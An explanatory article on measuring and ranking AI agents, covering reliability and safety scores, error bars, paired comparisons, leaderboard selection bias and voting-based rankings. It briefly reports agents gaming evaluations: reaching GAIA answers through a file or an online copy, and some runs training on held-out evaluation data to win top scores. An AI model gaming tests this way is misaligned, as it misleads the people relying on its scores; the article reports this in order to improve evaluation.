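The scores are on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard that lists models with a column for each metric. Accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges somewhat exaggerate how much more the agents differ in accuracy than in reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to improve. It may be fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate drops from 83% to 20%, a factor of about four, while the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about two.

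The lag is more surprising because, once accuracy is above 50%, further gains in accuracy give reliability scores some help. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of an earlier version, that they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically bring higher reliability, but the two aren't fully separate. An agent that always reports its true average success rate, and can't predict which tasks it will fail, gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The lowest possible outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.64 over the same range.

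The six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six most reliable, so choosing by accuracy alone would have produced the same shortlist. Their order differs, though, and the most reliable agent solves 74.6% of the tasks, over five percentage points fewer than the most accurate one. Reliability alone would be a poor guide to the lower-ranked agents, since one that solves 27.6% of the tasks has a reliability of 0.76, higher than the 0.73 of an agent that solves 52.8%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend showing reliability alongside accuracy.

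Scores from different versions of the dashboard aren't comparable. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, so a task solved in four runs out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. They also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file in their working directory or in an online copy of the benchmark, and they blocked access to both.

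### Limits of the measurements

The study used one harness for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles. A harness that checks an agent's work before submitting it might make the same model much more consistent. During the audit for the final version, the team found that missing software had made its GAIA harness fail on every task with a spreadsheet in a common format. An agent that fails this way every time is perfectly consistent, but the failure has little to do with the model.

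They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, that other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics, and that turning off random sampling may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Reasoning models don't let users turn it off, so they ran on their default settings, which makes them harder to compare with the other models.

Safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which can be inconsistent. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of evaluation systems three times and reached the same verdict every time in only 76.3% of cases. Spotting a skipped identity check is probably easier than choosing between two evaluations, but even a small error rate matters when violations are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, an agent that never breaks a rule gets a compliance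 score of 0.98, about the same as several agents on the dashboard.

### Should safety be part of the overall score?

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose the same measure of risk in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would otherwise lose almost nothing from its score. In their summary, they also say they left it out because they are still working out how to measure it.

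Averaging safety with other dimensions can hide serious violations. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If an agent commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 100, its safety score is 0.99. In an average of four dimensions, this would lower its overall score by 0.0025, and a rise of 0.01 in consistency would offset it. The violation could be deleting a customer database, which no company would accept in exchange for slightly steadier running costs.

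The same objection applies to the safety score. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in four tasks out of 100 also gets 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 equals 0.01 × 1. Under these weights, one deleted database counts the same as four misfiled documents. On Princeton University's dashboard, the second most reliable agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks but still has a safety score of 0.97. As well as keeping safety in its own column, a card should give the number of violations at each level of severity and the number of runs they were counted over.

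There is still a reasonable case for a single number, because someone with fifty agents has to sort them somehow, and a reader faced with a dozen columns may just look at the first. Developers can also advertise whichever column suits them. Cao and colleagues' stricter success rate, which counts a run only if it breaks no rules, is probably the best candidate, because success on a task can't compensate for a violation on that task. But it treats a misquoted policy and an unauthorised cancellation alike, as the researchers acknowledge, and because it is an average over tasks, an agent that does serious damage once in 100 tasks would lose only one percentage point.

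Averaging over tasks always shrinks the effect of a rare disaster on the score, whatever goes into the average. The alternative is a limit that no other score can offset. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose one for banks, under which an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement doesn't receive a reliability profile, however well it performs on average. A single number can then rank the agents that pass.

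A limit only works if the test is large enough to catch the failure. The 26 τ-bench tasks, run five times each, make 130 runs. An agent that does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs would still have zero severe violations on its card about 88% of the time.

Which metrics belong on a card depends on who sees the agent's work before it takes effect. If an agent issues refunds without review, the buyer needs its success rate, the share of tasks it solves on every run, and the number of severe violations. If a programmer reads every change a coding agent proposes, inconsistent suggestions are mostly a nuisance, and success rate and cost may be enough for a first comparison. Rabanser and colleagues point out that high consistency would be a defect in a brainstorming tool, because users want different ideas each time.

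## Telling a real lead from luck and from unequal tests

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. Snorkel AI publishes a leaderboard for version 2.1, which has 89 tasks. These were its top four entries:

| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 87.4% ± 1.8 |
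| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.8% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 83.2% ± 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminus 2 | 80.5% ± 2.3 |

The agent in second place leads the third by 0.6 points and the fourth by 3.3. Either lead could come from a better agent, an easier test or good luck.

### Matching the conditions

The harness is part of the agent, so a buyer comparing finished agents should test each one in its own harness. Someone choosing a model for an existing harness should test every model in that harness. In both cases, the agents need the same tasks, benchmark version, machines, and limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for).

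The machines used to run a test can affect scores a good deal. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors on the test machines, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's software shut down any task that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's software was more lenient.

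The engineers then ran the same Claude model, in the same harness and on the same tasks, under six different ceilings. Three of them show the pattern:

| Ceiling | Tasks lost to machine errors | Success rate compared with the strictest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Here p is the probability of a change at least that large if the ceiling made no difference.

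Tripling the allowance prevented most of the crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. When the allowance was raised further, success rose by almost 4 points while machine errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. In one task, some models begin by installing many statistics libraries, which can use up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Which of two agents scores higher could therefore depend on the memory limit, so a buyer should test them with the memory they will have in use.

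The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair software and need less memory. Giving them five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic, which has rigorously tested only its own models, advises scepticism about leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. By that standard, the 0.6-point lead in the table is too small to rely on. The 3.3-point lead just passes, but the standard covers only differences between machines, not luck.

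Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources and chose limits that didn't affect the results, including an eight-hour time limit for every task. Agents with the same time limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. On their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A buyer who plans to cap spending should apply the same cap in the test.

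The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Under their new version numbering, a change in the first digit means every agent has to run again, so a score from version 3 can't be compared with one from version 4.

### The luck in a success rate

Even under identical conditions, two equally good agents will rarely get the same score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger collection of similar tasks. Suppose an agent would solve a share p of that collection. Its result on a random task is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from p, is

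p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of tasks solved out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Turning that number into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent scores 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the width of that interval would take 400 tasks.

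The formula fails for very high and very low scores. An agent that solves all 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, but an agent that fails one task in seven on average would also solve all 20 almost 5% of the time.

When two agents are tested separately, their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both agents score near 60% on 100 tasks, that standard error is 6.9 points, and one agent has to lead by about 14 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

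### Pairing the results

An evaluator can do better by giving both agents the same tasks and recording which ones each agent solved. Suppose agent A solves 66 tasks out of 100 and agent B solves 56:

| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 52 | 14 |
| **A fails it** | 4 | 30 |

Each task scores +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The mean is (14 − 4)/100 = 0.10, which is A's lead. The mean of the squares is 18/100 = 0.18, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17 and the standard error is √(0.17/100), or 4.1 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 2 to 18 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 6.9 points and widen the interval to between −3 and 23 points, which would leave open the possibility that B is just as good.

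Pairing helps because an easy set of tasks raises both scores and leaves the gap much the same. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. If their successes are unrelated, pairing gains nothing.

The covariance doesn't appear on either agent's card. In this example, A's interval is 57% to 75% and B's is 46% to 66%. These overlap widely, so a reader who saw only the cards would probably call it a tie. SeaView's comparison screen provides the missing counts by separating the tasks that only one agent solved. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) argues that one error bar per entry can't settle every comparison on a leaderboard, and asks leaderboards to publish their results for each question.

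Wang also shows how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two models each solve about half:

| Analysis | Smallest gap that stands out from luck |
|---|---|
| Separate, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate, averaging many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 2–4 points |

Readers who have only the published scores can use a rule of thumb that Wang derived from a large collection of model comparisons. With one answer per task, the standard error of the gap between two models tested on the same tasks is about the same as that of a single score. For one run through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at a success rate of 83%, the standard error is 4 points, so a lead of less than about 8 points, or two standard errors, would be weak evidence.

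The choice of metric also affects how many pairs of agents a test can tell apart. *UserSWE* (2026) gives eleven coding agents the same 72 tasks, with simulated users who follow the same script for every agent. Its own score, LDPR, separated 17 of the 55 pairs. Scoring agents on whether they eventually resolved each task separated only five.

### What counts as one result

Five runs on each of 100 tasks don't make 500 independent results. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

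(V + W/K)/n

V is the variance of the agent's true success rate across tasks, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Agents X and Y in the previous section both scored 60%. On 100 tasks, an agent like X always solves the same 60, so V is 0.24, W is 0, and the standard error stays at 4.9 points however many times it repeats each task. An agent like Y has a 60% chance on every task, so V is 0, W is 0.24, and five runs per task reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

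Some tasks are also related. If ten tasks use the same website, an agent that can't log in will fail all ten. Miller recommends adjusting the standard error for such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment made the standard error three times as large.

A company that will run the same ten jobs every night should test those jobs and can leave V out of the calculation. Most buyers want to know how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, so they need to include V. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its intervals included only the variation between runs. Readers should check what a "±" on a leaderboard covers before using it to compare agents.

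Variation between runs can change a ranking by itself. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) combined three models with two harnesses and ran each combination on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times with the models' usual randomness setting and ten times with it at zero. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting randomness to zero didn't make the scores steadier, and it cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then reached different solutions.

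Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in much more depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and its score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of the six combinations of three harnesses and two models 52 times. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, which was less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0107. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

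To estimate how many runs each agent needs, they use the approximation 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Detecting the differences they observed between harnesses would take between 39 and 113 runs per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that some whole benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, each agent needs nine runs to detect a 2-point gap and 36 to detect a 1-point gap. These estimates account only for variation between runs.

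For robots and game-playing agents, each episode counts as one result, provided the starting situations vary as they will in use. The standard error of the average return is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of episodes. The delivery robot that averaged 2 over five episodes had a standard deviation of 7.3, so its standard error is 3.3, which is larger than the average. In a simulator, evaluators can start both agents from the same positions and pair the returns.

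Judging a training method requires a sample of training seeds as well. One of the methods described earlier produced five robots with true average returns of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. Their standard deviation is 3.4, so the method's average of 3 has a standard error of 3.4/√5, or 1.5. Training more robots would reduce this standard error, but testing the same five for another million episodes wouldn't.

### Measures for a handful of training runs

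Training is expensive, so reinforcement learning researchers have often compared methods using only three to ten runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how using so few runs affects published results, and much current practice comes from their recommendations. They trained agents with five methods, 100 times each, on 26 Atari games. They drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

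The median score across games was still very uncertain after 50 runs. The method DER may be better than OTR, although OTR's published score was higher. A third method, CURL, appeared to beat DER partly because its published score was the best reached during training instead of the final one. When DER was also scored by its best result during training, it did far better than CURL's published result.

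Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving an interval with every score. Their software randomly redraws the runs for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. This works reasonably well with ten runs per game, but with three the interval is too narrow. They also recommend several ways to summarise the scores.

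The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting a comparison, as when two methods scored more than 50 times the human level on one game. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. However, it pools the runs from all the games, so if a method fails completely on six of the 26 games, the interquartile mean can leave out all of those failures.

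A performance profile is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each possible value. It includes the failures but doesn't show which tasks they happened on. Agents X and Y would have identical profiles, because each succeeds in 60% of its runs. When two agents' curves cross, you also can't tell from the profiles which agent is better overall.

The probability of improvement is the chance that one method beats another, by any margin, on a randomly chosen task. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that many of the improvements papers had claimed were only 50% to 70% likely. In one case, the supposedly better method had a 40% to 50% chance of winning.

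These measures can mislead someone choosing a finished agent. Suppose robot A has a return of 7 in 80 of 100 episodes. In the other 20, it wanders for ten minutes, hits eight things and never delivers the parcel, for a return of −50. Robot B has a return of 6 in every episode.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −4.4 | 6 |
| Interquartile mean | 7 | 6 |
| Chance of beating the other robot | 80% | 20% |
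| Share of episodes above 0 | 80% | 100% |

Robot A does better on both the interquartile mean and the probability of improvement, but no building manager would want it. Agarwal and colleagues designed these measures for comparing methods, where each run's score is already an average over many episodes. The last row of the table, which is one point on the performance profile, shows the problem. So does another of their measures, the optimality gap, which averages how far the scores fall short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 6, the average shortfall is 11.2 for robot A and 0 for robot B.

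Language-model agents can fail just as badly. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the software was reset to the same state before each run. A trimmed mean could discard the zero, which may be the result a customer most wants to know about.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose ten agents each have a true success rate of 60%, and an evaluator tests each of them on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 60 + 1.54 × 4.9, or 67.5%. With 50 equally good agents, the expected top score is 71%. The effect is somewhat smaller if the agents all do the same tasks, because an easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers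 all their scores together.

The agents on a real list usually differ in their true success rates. If those rates also had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the top scorer of ten would score about 70.7% on average but really succeed about 65.3% of the time. Choosing it is still sensible, since it is probably better than most of the others, but it would be a mistake to expect a 70.7% success rate in use.

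Testing the winner again on new tasks and reporting only the new result removes this bias. For the ten equal agents, the expected score on the second test is 60%. Averaging the two tests would keep half the bias and give 63.8%. Repeating the original tasks isn't enough, because the winner may have been lucky in which tasks it got as well as in how its runs went. A second test of 100 tasks would have the same standard error of 4.9 points, so a larger one would give a more precise estimate.

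Luck matters less to someone who needs one finished piece of work than to someone who needs an agent to use again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts at the flight-delay program reliably gave a better program, although three attempts weren't enough to tell which agent was better. A good program stays good even if the agent got lucky and might not do as well next time. The researchers chose the best attempt using one set of flights and scored it on another, which worked almost as well as choosing with the second set.

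They also found that ten of the 312 runs had broken the rules on using data, for example by training on the flights meant for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them, and excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. It is therefore worth reading what a winning run did before retesting it.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and then published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before Llama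 4's release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

The researchers simulated the benefit of testing many variants, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. They also tested real models on the site. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

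LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the bias would disappear as new votes came in. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up two reasons for a high score. A variant may be better than the rest, or it may have been lucky. The note counts only the luck as bias, because helping developers find the better variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

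The experiment with identical copies supports both sides. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between two copies is unremarkable, as LMArena said. But with the same standard error, the best of 27 identical variants would on average be rated about 21 points too high, which is more than the 17-point gap that had four other models in it. LMArena's lower estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the disagreement about luck is about how many votes each variant has when its developer chooses one.

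A better variant helps users only if they can get it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to around three variants at a time. The site, now called Arena, has adopted neither proposal. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. However, Arena has adopted a form of retesting. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. An earlier version of the policy, from LMArena, required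 2,000 new votes and applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

This works best if the site calculates the new rating from the new votes alone, which removes the original bias. If a variant won its place with 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones to them, about 60% of that bias will remain when the label comes off.

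## Turning several measurements into one ranking

When different agents lead on different metrics, someone has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another before the agents can be ranked, even if the measurements are reliable. Some ranking methods require the user to state this trade-off explicitly, while in others it is implicit in the calculation.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results. Metrics in different units first need a common scale. Developers often give the lowest value in the list a 0 and the highest a 1:

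scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose three agents have the following scores, higher is better on both metrics, and the weights are equal:

| Agent | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Scaled values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 70 | 0.75 + 1.00 | 1.75 |
| A | 90 | 50 | 1.00 + 0.33 | 1.33 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

B comes first. Then the developer adds agent D, which is poor on the first metric and far ahead on the second:

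| Agent | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Scaled values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 1.00 + 0.06 | 1.06 |
| D | 40 | 200 | 0 + 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 0.80 + 0.19 | 0.99 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.20 + 0 | 0.20 |

A is now first and B third, although their scores have not changed. A leads B by 10 points on metric 1 and trails by 20 on metric 2, so A should rank above B only if a point on metric 1 is worth more than two points on metric 2. In the first list, metric 1 spans 40 points and metric 2 spans 30, so a point on metric 1 is worth 0.75 points on metric 2. Adding D widens the spans to 50 and 160, so a point on metric 1 is then worth 3.2 points on metric 2.

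Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100% for a success rate, prevents new agents from changing the order of the old ones. The designer still has to decide how much of one metric is worth a given amount of another, but only once and in public.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes the weights of its Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the total each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The coding quarter consists of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%). Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 on the index. A 10-point difference on Terminal-Bench alone would produce that lead. A company that wants an agent only for coding would do better to ignore the total and combine the two coding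 tests, weighting FrontierCode 60% and Terminal-Bench 40% if it accepts their relative weights in the index.

The choice of tests matters as much as the weights. For version 5, the company added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. It reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests may account for some of the increase.

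Weighted sums let good scores offset a severe safety violation, and they also undervalue all-rounders. If three agents score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45), no pair of weights ranks the third agent first, because one of the specialists always gets at least 50% of the possible total and the third agent always gets 45%. A user who needs an agent that is passable at both jobs might want the third one.

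### Average rank

Ranking the agents on each metric and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of combining different units. In the three-agent list, A is first on metric 1 and second on metric 2, and B is the reverse, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. After D is added, they still tie, at 2 each.

Other newcomers can break the tie. An agent with (60, 60) lands between A and B on metric 2 only. This pushes A down to third on that metric, so B wins with an average rank of 1.5 to A's 2. An agent with (85, 30) lands between them on metric 1 only, and A wins by the same margin. Neither newcomer is a serious candidate, since B beats the first on both metrics and A beats the second on both.

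Average rank assumes that only the order of the agents on each metric matters. A difference of one cent per task counts as much as a difference of eight dollars if no other agent is in between. It also magnifies the effect of luck, because agents with nearly equal scores can move several places when the test is repeated. It makes most sense when the metrics have nothing in common and nobody can justify how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

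### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Some agents have no score of their own, only wins and losses against other agents. The Elo system, which chess players have used for decades, gives each agent a rating r and predicts the probability that agent i beats agent j:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead to 91%. After each game, the software adds K × (result − p) to the agent's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the agent's predicted chance of winning. If K is 20, the winner of a game between equally rated agents gains 10 points and the loser drops 10.

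The Bradley–Terry model makes the same kind of prediction but fits all the games at once. Each agent has a strength s, and i beats j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). The software adjusts the strengths until every agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Taking 400 × log₁₀(s) converts a strength into an Elo rating. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that ratings updated game by game never converge, which is useful if the players are changing, while a fit to all the games does converge. Fitting all the games at once is therefore better for trained agents that no longer change. Arena uses Bradley–Terry for the leaderboards it builds from pairwise votes.

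Both methods assume that one number per agent is enough to predict every match. A tournament published in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides data to check this assumption. The researchers trained a neural network to play a version of noughts and crosses in which a player needs four in a row on a 9-by-4 board. They then made five variants by adding random noise to one layer of the network. Each pair of agents played 1,000 games, and each agent also played 1,000 against an opponent that chose squares at random.

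| Agent | Wins in 5,000 tournament games | Wins in 1,000 games against agent 6 | Win rate against the random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,470 | 975 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 3,811 | 964 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 2,712 | 778 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 2,017 | 858 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1,474 | 909 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 503 | | 48.0% |

Agent 4 beat agent 5 by 592 games to 408 and ranked well above it. But agent 5 did better than agent 4 against both the random player and agent 6. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so luck is unlikely to explain these results.

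Agents 3 and 4 are even harder to rank. Agent 3 won only 526 of their 1,000 games against each other, but finished with 695 more wins overall. It won 321 more games than agent 4 against agent 5, 272 more against agent 2 and 130 more against agent 1, while agent 4 won 80 more against agent 6. If only agents 3, 4 and 6 had entered, agent 4 would have come first, with 1,332 wins to agent 3's 1,304. Bradley–Terry would also have put agent 4 first, because it always ranks agents by total wins when every pair plays the same number of games.

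The individual matches don't fit the model either. Agent 3 beat agent 4 at odds of 526/474, or 1.11, and agent 4 beat agent 5 at odds of 592/408, or 1.45. Under Bradley–Terry, these odds multiply, so agent 3 should beat agent 5 at odds of 1.61, a 62% chance. It actually won 91% of those games. Fitting the model to all 15,000 tournament games raises the prediction to about 77%, but the fitted model also predicts that agent 3 beats agent 4 about 66% of the time, and it actually won 53%.

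Choosing the opponents is therefore much like choosing weights. Someone who wants an agent to play against beginners should look at results against weak players, and agent 5 may be better than agent 4 for that purpose.

### Cycles, copies and voting

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to Elo. The first is that Elo can't represent cycles. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even match between any two, although one is certain to win.

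Second, copies of an agent can distort the ratings. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, most games involve a B, and Elo's prediction for A against C falls to about 63%. Copies can also change the order of the ranking. In the tournament above, agent 4 would gain 80 more wins than agent 3 from each extra copy of agent 6, so nine extra copies would put agent 4 ahead.

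Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. A voting rule then combines the ballots. The rules differ in what they guarantee:

| Rule | How it orders the agents | Always finds an agent that beats every other head to head | Unaffected by copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | No | No |
| Borda | Average rank | No | No |
| Copeland | Number of rivals an agent beats on most tasks | Yes | No |
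| Ranked pairs | Accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Solves a game in which the majorities are the payoffs, and can split first place by probability | Yes | Yes |

In their pentathlon example, agent C finishes above A in three of the five events and above B in three, while A finishes above B in four. A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so Elo and Borda rank them equal. Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries put C first because it beats each rival in a majority of events. If each game counted as a vote, these three rules would also put agent 3 first in the small tournament with agents 4 and 6, because agent 3 beat both of them.

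No rule that always returns a definite winner can have both of these properties. One is that it picks the agent that beats every other, if there is one. The other, which seems reasonable to expect, is that an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set. Maximal lotteries achieves both by returning probabilities. For rock, paper and scissors, it gives each a probability of one third, which is accurate but doesn't help a user who has to choose one.

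In practice the choice of rule may matter little. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine rules to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and Rainbow came first under all nine. Only A3C changed its place relative to the others. It came second under plurality because it won many games outright, but only fifth under Borda and Copeland. A3C is therefore worth considering as a specialist for particular games, but probably not as a dependable all-rounder.

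They also ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using about 28,000 games, and tested how well each ranking predicted the finishing order in 3,000 other games. Copeland made fewer errors than Elo, as did approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes near the top. Borda made more errors than Elo. So voting can beat Elo, but whether it does depends on the voting method.

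All these rules discard the size of a win. If P beats Q by one point on three tasks and loses by 40 on the other two, P wins the vote, although Q's average is 15.4 points higher. When the scores share a meaningful scale, such as success rate or money, the size of these differences is what a buyer most needs to know.

### Game-theoretic ratings

In another family of methods, a hypothetical opponent chooses the tasks. In Nash averaging, one player picks an agent and tries to score high, while the other picks a task and tries to keep the score low. Each agent's rating is its average score on the mixture of tasks that the second player settles on. Adding copies of a task or an agent doesn't change the ratings.

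This makes the method very selective. On the same Atari data, Lanctot and colleagues found that it used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and a random one, the method replaced three of the four games. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task GPT-4 didn't win, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. This rating would be sensible if an adversary could choose the agent's jobs, but most buyers know roughly what the jobs will be.

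Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend the protection against copies to situations with more than two players and to players whose interests only partly conflict. They suggest viewing a chatbot leaderboard as a game for three, in which two players choose models and the third chooses a prompt. Imagine a coordinator who recommends a combination of choices, a, with probability σ(a). The rating of an agent x is the average amount that a player would gain by ignoring the recommendations and always choosing x:

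rating(x) = Σ σ(a) × [payoff with x in place of the recommended choice − payoff under a]

The algorithm picks the probabilities that minimize the largest possible gain. It fixes the ratings of the agents at that limit, then repeats the step for the rest. Every rating is zero or below, and agents with ratings near zero are strong.

For example, rock-paper-scissors can be scored with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If rock is entered twice, the average scores against the four entries are 0.25 for paper, 0 for each rock and −0.25 for scissors. Paper ranks first only because rock, which it beats, appears twice. Deviation ratings give all four entries zero, the same as before the duplication.

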